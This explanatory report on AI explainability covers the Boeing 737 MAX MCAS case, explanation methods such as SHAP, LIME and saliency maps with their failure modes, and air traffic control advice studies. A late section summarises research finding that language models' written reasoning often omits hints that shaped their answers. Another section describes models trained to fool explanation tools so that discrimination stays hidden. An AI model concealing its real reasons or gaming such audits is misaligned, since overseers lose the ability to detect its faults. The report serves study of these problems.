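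Several of the losses in the pump example fit none of Burrell's categories well. They happened because it was nobody's job to ask. The person who labelled early replacements as failures was not hiding the decision and could have explained it without any mathematics, and the plant's engineers were not keeping the repeated readings secret. These losses are probably the easiest to remedy, because a written labelling policy and one meeting between the two groups of engineers would have prevented both.

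Operators can lack knowledge of a model for reasons other than its scale. Scale played no part in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software followed rules that engineers had written. Boeing could have explained all of them to pilots.

### What pilots did not know about the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Much of what is publicly known about the 737 MAX's development comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

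In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits too low to the ground for these engines, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to pitch up too far in certain manoeuvres, and the controls no longer felt as smooth as FAA rules require.

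Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents, the sensor in use gave falsely high readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

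Boeing considered giving pilots an MCAS warning light, and a design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up. The light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have warned of a false activation, but pilots would at least have learned from it that the system existed. Boeing dropped the idea. One of its chief engineers later testified that the speed trim system already had a light that served the same purpose, since Boeing regarded MCAS as part of that system. Boeing staff were still discussing the question in May 2014. An internal email rated an MCAS failure as minor if the crew received a warning and major if they did not, but it also contained the question "what would the crew do?"

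Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little. Training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive, and airlines already had many pilots who flew the 737. In June 2013, a Boeing employee warned in a meeting summary that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that extended MCAS to lower speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had argued that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

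Even Boeing's own chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing never shared this finding with the FAA, its customers or pilots. Business Jet Traveler, summarising the committee's findings, adds that an alert meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, and that Boeing also failed to disclose this.

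The last loss of information happened at the airline. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem. He told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that they had used the stabiliser's cut-out switches. The next day's crew therefore did not know what had saved the aircraft, and they fought more than 20 MCAS activations before losing control.

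Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In September 2020 it wrote to the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee accepts that regulators and some airlines knew of MCAS, but says that Boeing played it down. Under either account, pilots could have been unaware of the system. Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor crew training covered MCAS, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

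The missing information was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors, including weaknesses in flying and communication that the crew had already shown in training. One of the investigators said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, which confused the pilots before MCAS activated. Boeing told pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but the Ethiopian crash still followed. Knowing that a system exists is evidently not enough for a crew that has to recognise its failure among several alarms and respond within seconds.

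Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, use the Boeing 737 MAX accidents to distinguish two meanings of transparency. With "seeing-into" transparency, operators can see what the automation is doing and why. With "seeing-through" transparency, the automation works so smoothly that operators do not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that Boeing, with the FAA's approval, deliberately moved from the first to the second because the company wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot to intervene.

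According to the committee's evidence, Boeing considered in its hazard assessments how quickly a pilot would react to a false activation. This suggests that Boeing relied on pilots to intervene while leaving them unaware of the system they would have to stop.

Skraaning and colleagues do not recommend showing operators everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers seem to have little need to know how it works. Showing more of how automation works can also overload people, as a 2009 control-room experiment demonstrated. They speculate that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors and if maintenance and cockpit design had been better. For learned models that nobody fully understands, they suggest "attainable comprehension", in which operators receive a simplified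 account that helps them judge an otherwise opaque output.

Skraaning and colleagues want designers to test whatever they choose in realistic situations with people. There was little operational experience to draw on when Skraaning and colleagues wrote. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later journal article on the case, observes that research on transparency had produced models and experiments but no reflections on real crews' experiences.

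### How developers find out what operators need

Boeing decided what pilots needed to know. Developers of learned models can instead ask operators what they need to know, although people who have never used such a model may struggle to say what they want explained.

One way round this is to describe a situation and ask people what information they would want in it. Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) did this with 16 nuclear stakeholders in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do*. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) reports that the answers were then compared with how people explain things to each other. Sixteen interviews can reveal questions a designer had not thought of. But they record what people expect to want, and someone who asks for a detailed explanation in an interview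 may ignore it during an alarm.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design that answers questions about why a system did something and why it cannot do something. Their example is a robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste. An operator might ask why it went to point C instead of point B, and the robot would answer that its sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector might ask why the robot cannot go to a point close to a waste drum. The software would try out the instruction internally and report which safety rule blocks it. In an emergency, the answers should be shorter.

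These explanations are possible because a rule-based program makes the robot's main decisions, while learned models handle narrower tasks such as recognising objects in images. The robot can report that it avoided an obstacle, but not why its vision model classified a shadow as one. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator the image, so that a person can check it. They had not yet built the system when they published the design.

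EXPLAIN, a European research project with 15 partners and eight use cases, tested prototypes with operators between 2022 and 2025. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the project's guidebook, describes how the partners studied people's tasks at sites such as power plants and pulp mills, designed explanations for them, and revised the designs after user tests.

Operators reason about causes, while common explanation methods often reflect correlations, and this may be the most important finding for designers. For example, a display might rank a valve's position as the main reason for a forecast because the valve usually moves when the pressure changes. An operator who knows that the pressure is the cause could reasonably conclude that the model is wrong, even if its forecast is good. Operators also tended not to distinguish the model from the software that explains it, so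 a poor explanation could make them distrust a sound model, and they could overrate a poor model if its explanation was persuasive.

In one test of a dashboard for flotation, a process that separates minerals from ore, operators found an overview of sensor trends more useful than a list of the available models. Some struggled with a band showing the forecast's uncertainty. Comparisons with similar past situations were helpful in principle but confusing on the screen, because the old trends lay on top of the current ones. The guidebook also warns that operators in such tests tend to talk about the process, and advises facilitators to steer them back to the model's output. That advice suits a usability test, but the habit suggests that operators want help with the process more than an account of the model.

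EXPLAIN had to work with prototypes because few industrial sites used mature AI. Its findings show how people respond to an unfamiliar tool and might not hold after a year of daily use. The evaluation was also not independent, because the automation company ABB designed the flotation dashboard with the mining company Boliden.

Idaho National Laboratory (2024) takes a similar approach for nuclear plants. It asks staff with different jobs and levels of expertise how they interpret a display of a model's outputs and measures of the explanation's quality, then adapts the display. The laboratory planned a wider user study.

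Even a well-designed screen may leave questions that only colleagues can answer. *Explicabilité et conditions d'appropriation de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2024 French study by Ferguson, Rodriguez and colleagues, examined AI at work in the process industry, banking and the food industry. They argue for "situated explicability", an explanation based on the work people actually do. They think this requires places where staff can discuss the system, local managers who help them make sense of it, and a role for workers at every stage of design. At the pump plant, this could mean a weekly meeting where analysts and technicians compare the model's alerts with what they found inside the pumps. However, the study is about how workers come to adopt AI, and three cases cannot establish whether such discussions reduce errors.

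Hospitals have more experience of experts working alongside learned models. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2026) reports on 18 months spent with a Norwegian team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first tried to explain the model's inner workings, but this did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the model's prediction worked better because clinicians could check the prediction against their own assessment.

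Only three clinicians and nine infants took part, and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided on treatment. The study therefore measured whether they trusted the model, not whether it improved their decisions. The graph also depended on the clinicians' expertise. Adelard points out that organisations may introduce AI so that they can employ less skilled staff, who would have no assessment of their own for comparison.

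Even experts do not always make the comparison. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account, by working out how each result related to what they could see themselves. A radiologist can look at a scan again, and a pump analyst may have time to do something similar, but the Lion Air crew did not.

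## What explanation tools compute and where they fail

The radiologists who regularly used AI results had to work out for themselves how each result related to the scan. Explanation software should make that easier. It takes a trained model and one of its outputs and computes an account of which inputs mattered. The common types are Shapley values, local surrogate models, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. Each computes something specific, but often not what the person using the system wants to know.

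### Shapley values

Suppose a pump model has two inputs, vibration and temperature, and an alarm sounds when its score passes 0.50. The score is 0.10 when both inputs are normal, 0.30 when only vibration is high, 0.20 when only temperature is high, and 0.90 when both are high. A pump scores 0.90, and the analyst wants to know how much of that score comes from vibration.

There is no obvious answer, because high vibration adds 0.20 to the score of a cool pump but 0.70 to the score of a hot one. The Shapley value is an average of such contributions. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an explanation method based on the Shapley value.

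SHAP needs the model, the input in question and some reference data that represent an ordinary case. Starting from the reference, it switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score that each input causes. For input i among n inputs, the share is:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out i. The score v(S) is what the model gives when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. Two inputs have only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

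Vibration: ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45

Temperature: ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

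The exact calculation takes much more computation as sensors are added. Thirty sensors form over a billion groups, so software usually works from a sample of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports a faster way to get exact results for models made of decision trees.

### Reading a share as an effect

Bringing the temperature back to normal would lower the model's score from 0.90 to 0.30 and stop the alarm. Removing the vibration alone would also stop it, by lowering the score to 0.20. An analyst who sees "vibration 0.45, temperature 0.35" could easily misread each figure as the amount the score would fall if that problem were fixed. The analyst would then expect a normal temperature to leave the score at 0.55, with the alarm still on, and might order two repairs when either one would have cleared it.

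The shares understate both effects because the two high readings together add 0.50 beyond what they add separately. SHAP splits this extra 0.50 evenly between them, but either repair removes all of it, which a display of only the two shares cannot show.

Even the correct figure of 0.70 describes the model, not the pump. Aiming a fan at the bearing housing would lower the temperature reading and therefore the score, but the bearing would keep wearing. Specialists misread such figures too. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's share. No standard attribution method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions.

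The shares also depend on the reference, or baseline. An engineer might reasonably compare the alarming pump with one that runs hot anyway:

| Reference | Its score | Vibration's share | Temperature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pump with both readings normal | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| A pump that always runs hot | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| A pump that always vibrates strongly | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
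| Half normal pumps, half hot ones | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.175 |

Every row is correct. Each shows why this pump scores higher than a particular alternative, and temperature cannot explain a difference between two hot pumps. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. By that standard, a console that shows shares without naming the baseline is faulty.

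Correlated inputs also cause problems. A bearing that vibrates badly usually heats up as well, so the training data may include no pump with high vibration and a normal temperature. The 0.30 in the calculation is then a guess about a kind of pump that rarely exists. Another version of SHAP avoids such guesses by averaging over pumps that actually vibrated strongly, most of which were also hot. But if the two readings always rose together, this version would give temperature half the credit even in a model that used only vibration. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor.

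Lefebvre Renard and colleagues have the same doubt about their own example of express and local trains. They write that its nine features are probably correlated, so SHAP is likely to represent the model's decision-making poorly.

### Surrogates, saliency maps and counterfactuals

LIME approximates a complicated model near a single input with a much simpler one, called a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, including one whose internals the user cannot see. The software first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It switches random parts off, often thousands of times, and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and reports the few parts with the largest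 coefficients. Formally, it looks for the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, πₓ is the weight given to closeness, L measures how badly g matches f near the input, and Ω penalises complicated formulas.

The weighting can change the explanation considerably. The pump model has only four versions of the input. If LIME weights them equally, its coefficients are 0.45 and 0.35, the same as the Shapley shares. If it puts nearly all the weight on the versions closest to the actual pump, the coefficients approach 0.70 and 0.60, the real effects of each repair. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting the weights by rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's random sampling adds to the uncertainty.

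Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that patches of an image cannot explain a model that recognises old photographs by their sepia tone, and that no linear formula will fit a model that is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest telling the user how well the formula fits.

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the model's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, which produced the heat map of the train's bogie, computes gradients for larger regions in one of the network's last layers. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

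A gradient can be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Similarly, a pump whose score is almost at its maximum could get a map that gives vibration little weight. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual input, but the user again has to choose the baseline.

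Saliency maps can also be computed for inputs other than images. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a model to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. Two of the model's six inputs were the coordinates of the zone's centre, and these dominated the map when the aircraft was near the zone. The target became more important later. They conclude that the model's priority shifted from safety to reaching its goal.

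That conclusion is doubtful, because they describe the zone as fixed in the middle of the grid. If it never moved during training, its coordinates were constants, and the model had no data to learn how a different position would matter. The gradient then shows how the formula would react to a change that never occurred in training. The model did avoid the zone, but it could have learned to do so from the aircraft's position alone.

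A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. The user supplies the model, the input x and the desired result, and the software searches for the closest alternative x′ that achieves it:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.50

For the pump, the answer might be that the alarm would not have sounded at a normal temperature. The analyst wrongly tried to read this information from the SHAP shares. A normal vibration reading would also have prevented the alarm, and the distance measure d determines which of the two answers the analyst sees. The search can also return a combination of readings that no real pump could produce. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) combines the approaches by using Shapley values to find the factors that work for or against a classification.

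### Methods that disagree

An engineer who runs two tools on the same alert may get two different lists of reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered it. They then applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news and photographs.

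For the news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to researchers and industry practitioners and asked how they would decide between them. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

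Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the pump example, 0.45 and 0.70 are both correct figures for vibration because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey advise engineers to count a difference as a real disagreement only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, treat absent inputs the same way and have run on enough samples. These checks are feasible for an engineer but probably not for an analyst responding to an alert.

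Newer methods have not solved the problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares several of them on one medical scan, with the same prediction throughout. Some maps highlighted a narrow area near the bottom, while others spread over much of the image.

Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare users some confusion, but the methods could still all be wrong when they agree.

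### Maps that barely depend on the model

If a heat map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

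Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the model was randomised. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any learned model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

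In inspection work, a map that neatly traces a crack in an ultrasonic scan looks convincing, but these results show that it may trace the crack only because cracks have edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the images and the task. It describes a version in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the right label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so its failure in the original test does not rule it out for every purpose.

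Researchers still use the tests in 2026, but the result can depend on how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) finds that maps from LIME and SHAP keep a structural similarity of about 0.86 after full randomisation, although the pixel rankings before and after have little in common. Both methods divide the image into patches before they run the model, so the borders of the patches stay the same. In *qZACH-ViT*, one map scored 0.963 on a common similarity measure after randomisation, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but the overlap between its top tenth of patches before and after was 0.109, about what chance would produce.

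*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as a complementary check because the test has known shortcomings. Sarpong and Commey consider passing it necessary but not sufficient. A duty holder that receives heat maps from a supplier could reasonably ask whether the method passed such a test on this type of model, and by which measure.

### Explanations that someone can manipulate

Sarpong and Commey describe two kinds of attack, both known well before 2025. In one, Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues altered images in ways people could barely see. The prediction stayed almost the same, but they could change the heat map nearly however they wanted. Many networks are vulnerable because they consist of a huge number of linear pieces. The output continues without a break from one piece to the next, but its slope changes abruptly, and simple saliency maps show the slope.

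In the other attack, Slack and colleagues altered the model. LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial combinations of inputs, which often don't resemble real data. Slack and colleagues trained a model that discriminated in real cases but not in artificial ones, so the tools' explanations did not show the discrimination.

A supplier could use the same trick to hide, for example, that a pump model relied mainly on the pump's age. An independent assessor who ran the explanation tool again would get the same false result, because the model itself produces it. Comparing the scores of real pumps that differ in age but have similar readings would be more useful. Explanations can also mislead without any intent to deceive, since a model may behave quite differently on combinations of inputs it has never seen than it does in service.

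Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting the tools to realistic inputs. That requires a second model of which inputs are realistic, and that model also has to be validated.

### What no attribution method can do

Better software will not remove every weakness. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet three reasonable requirements at once: the shares add up to the change in the score, the shares for a model that is the sum of two others equal the sum of theirs, and the shares are a faithful guide to the model's behaviour.

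Suppose a model's only input is a pump's vibration, and its score is 0.10 at a normal level of vibration and 0.90 at the present level. The shares must add up to the difference between the two scores, so vibration gets 0.80 whatever the model does in between. Vibration gets this share if the score climbs steadily, but also if it peaks at 0.95 just below the present level and then drops back to 0.90. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the share whether slightly reducing the vibration would lower the score, as in the first case, or raise it, as in the second.

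Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here, the analyst could enter a slightly lower vibration reading and look at the new score.

### Reasons that a language model states

Attribution remains largely an open problem for large language models, according to Sarpong and Commey. It requires a lot of computation, a model can give different answers to the same question, and it is unclear whether to explain single words or whole passages. People tend to read the model's own explanation instead. For example, an engineer who uses a language model to sort equipment reports by severity might ask the model why it rated one report as minor.

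The model generates its reasons the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the rating. In ISO/IEC terms, the reasons may justify the rating without being the rationale for it. Researchers can test this by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the stated reasons mention it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In one test, the right answer to every sample question was option A, and the models then chose A too often on new questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answers on other grounds and rarely mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

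Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out information they used. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions. In the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

Newer systems have replaced both models, so the percentages may no longer hold. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to solve without it, because the model then has to do part of the work in the text. On this view, the engineer should put little weight on the stated reasons for a simple severity rating and more on a long calculation of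 remaining pump life. The engineer could also check the steps of that calculation, even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer.

### Debugging and validation

Explanation tools have a better record with engineers looking for faults in a model. These engineers have time to examine many cases, and a misleading explanation does little harm if they test what it suggests.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy on a fresh set of websites was only 57 per cent. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test but reached 69 per cent on the websites. People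 without machine-learning expertise could usually tell from the explanations which version would do better.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood on snow, and it learned to recognise the snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, snow is a very easy flaw to see, and the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

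Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report a similar use in the railway industry, which applies local explanations to models that recognise trackside signals so that data scientists and business experts can see which parts of an image a model relied on. The system they cite was trained on images taken by trains on French main lines. Such a model might rely on a gantry behind the signal instead of the lamps, and so pass every test on those lines but fail elsewhere. If a heat map suggested this, an engineer could cover the gantry in the images and run the model again to check, without having to trust the heat map.

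A heat map of one frame cannot explain how this system identifies a blinking signal, because the result depends on a sequence of frames. But anyone can read the handwritten rule it uses, which classes a signal as blinking when the lamp is dark in 30 to 70 per cent of recent frames. Just by studying the misclassified images, its developers found that it struggled with several conditions, including very poor light, distant signals, curved track and cluttered yards. They improved its accuracy by removing near-duplicates and wrong labels from the training data.

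These models are object detectors, which locate and name things in an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the randomisation tests to such models, so engineers can check a heat-map method before using it on signals.

AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), which describes a research project on driverless trains, suggests that explanations could also help with safety approval by convincing certification authorities that AI-based sensors have been properly trained. Such explanations would be stronger evidence if the applicant also showed that the explanation method depends on the model.

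### The case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She wrote that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the model in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Users cannot tell which cases the explanation gets wrong.

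The pump example supports her argument. Its four scores fit on a small card, which is a complete interpretable model. An analyst can see from the card that either repair would clear the alarm, which the two Shapley shares do not show.

Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared quantities. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as a proprietary risk score used in American courts. She proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well.

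Others are less optimistic about accuracy. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues say the same of deep neural networks. Much depends on the data. Pump readings are the kind Rudin had in mind, and a plant could find out which type of model is more accurate for its own pumps by having the supplier fit both to the same records.

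Photographs are harder, because no short list of rules about single pixels will recognise a railway signal. Rudin and others have developed networks that compare parts of an image with typical parts from the training data and base the decision on the similarities. *Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) applies this approach to railway objects. A person can see which parts the network matched, but a deep network still computes the similarity, so it may be unclear why two parts were judged similar.

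A simple type of model also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing errors.

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that explanations are worth having only when their total benefits exceed their costs, which include creating and storing records of decisions. If inspectors recheck every weld, an opaque model that finds more defects than an explainable one may be the better choice.

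Lefebvre Renard and colleagues agree with Rudin about safety functions. They call a model that is interpretable by design the "only safe way" at present to ensure that an explanation is trustworthy, and cite a rule-based system for railway interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements. They still support post-hoc tools for debugging. The two positions are compatible because a misleading heat map is less dangerous in debugging, where it may waste an engineer's afternoon, than in operation, where a driver who relied on it might pass a red signal.

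## How air traffic controllers respond to explained advice

An air traffic controller who handles aircraft at cruising height must keep every pair at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are flying at 480 knots on courses that cross at 68 degrees, and will reach the crossing point together. The gap between them shrinks by about 9 nautical miles a minute, so software that predicts flight paths ten minutes ahead can flag the conflict when they are still about 90 nautical miles apart. It can also propose a new heading or height for one of them. The controller then accepts, alters or rejects the proposal while watching perhaps 20 other aircraft.

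A controller can usually see the conflict and could solve it without help, whereas the pump analyst may not know whether there is a fault at all. There are also several good solutions. Either aircraft can turn left or right, slightly now or more sharply in a few minutes, and they can pass 6 or 10 miles apart. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe earlier research in which controllers from seven countries broadly agreed on principles, such as moving as few aircraft as possible. But in another project, controllers were more consistent with themselves than with each other in the exact manoeuvre they chose.

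A designer can try to make the software propose what the individual controller would have done, or have it explain why it proposes something else.

### Advice that resembles the controller's own solution

Researchers in the European project MUFASA recorded how 16 controllers solved conflicts, disguised the recordings, and later showed each controller their own solutions as if they were the computer's advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

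Its successor, MAHALO, tested both approaches together in two simulations, one in Italy and one in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six situations repeated six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. They faced two of the six situations nine times each, once for each combination of three kinds of advice and three displays. The aircraft's courses crossed at 68 degrees in one situation and at 134 degrees in the other.

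The personal advice imitated the controller's own solutions. The group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. The optimised advice came from a model that used no data from controllers and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. Westin and colleagues had planned to train the personal models too, but had too little data from each person, so they built these models from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

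The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added a diagram that marked in red the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The third also had a short text describing the solution and the intended separation. None showed how the model had computed its proposal, which feature attribution attempts to do.

The MAHALO results come from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, but publications about the project disagree on how many took part. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 35 in the abstract and 36 in the text, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) also gives 36. Westin and colleagues, who report the results in full, give 34, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data. The project's web page, *SIM2B data collection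 completed*, lists 16 Swedish controllers, which fits a total of 34. The figure of 36 probably includes two people who did only the first session, because the researchers collected 1,296 solutions there, 36 from each of 36 people.

The advice that controllers preferred was different in each situation:

| Simulation and crossing angle | Rated most like own solution | Highest agreement | Usually accepted unchanged |
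|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant difference | Depended on the display | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Personal and optimised | Personal |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Controllers in Italy preferred the optimised advice to the advice built to imitate them, but they also rated it as closer to what they would have done, so their preference does not show that personalisation failed. The personal models imitated them poorly because each relied on only six solutions per situation and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned and in which direction. The optimised advice in Italy aimed to keep the aircraft 6 to 8 miles apart with a small, early turn. In Sweden, where the researchers had given the model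 different options, the optimised advice came more than a minute later and aimed for over 10 miles.

Agreement therefore rose with the similarity that controllers perceived, whichever model produced the advice. This is weaker evidence than MUFASA's, because controllers gave both ratings in the same pause, just after responding. A controller who liked a proposal might have rated it as similar for that reason.

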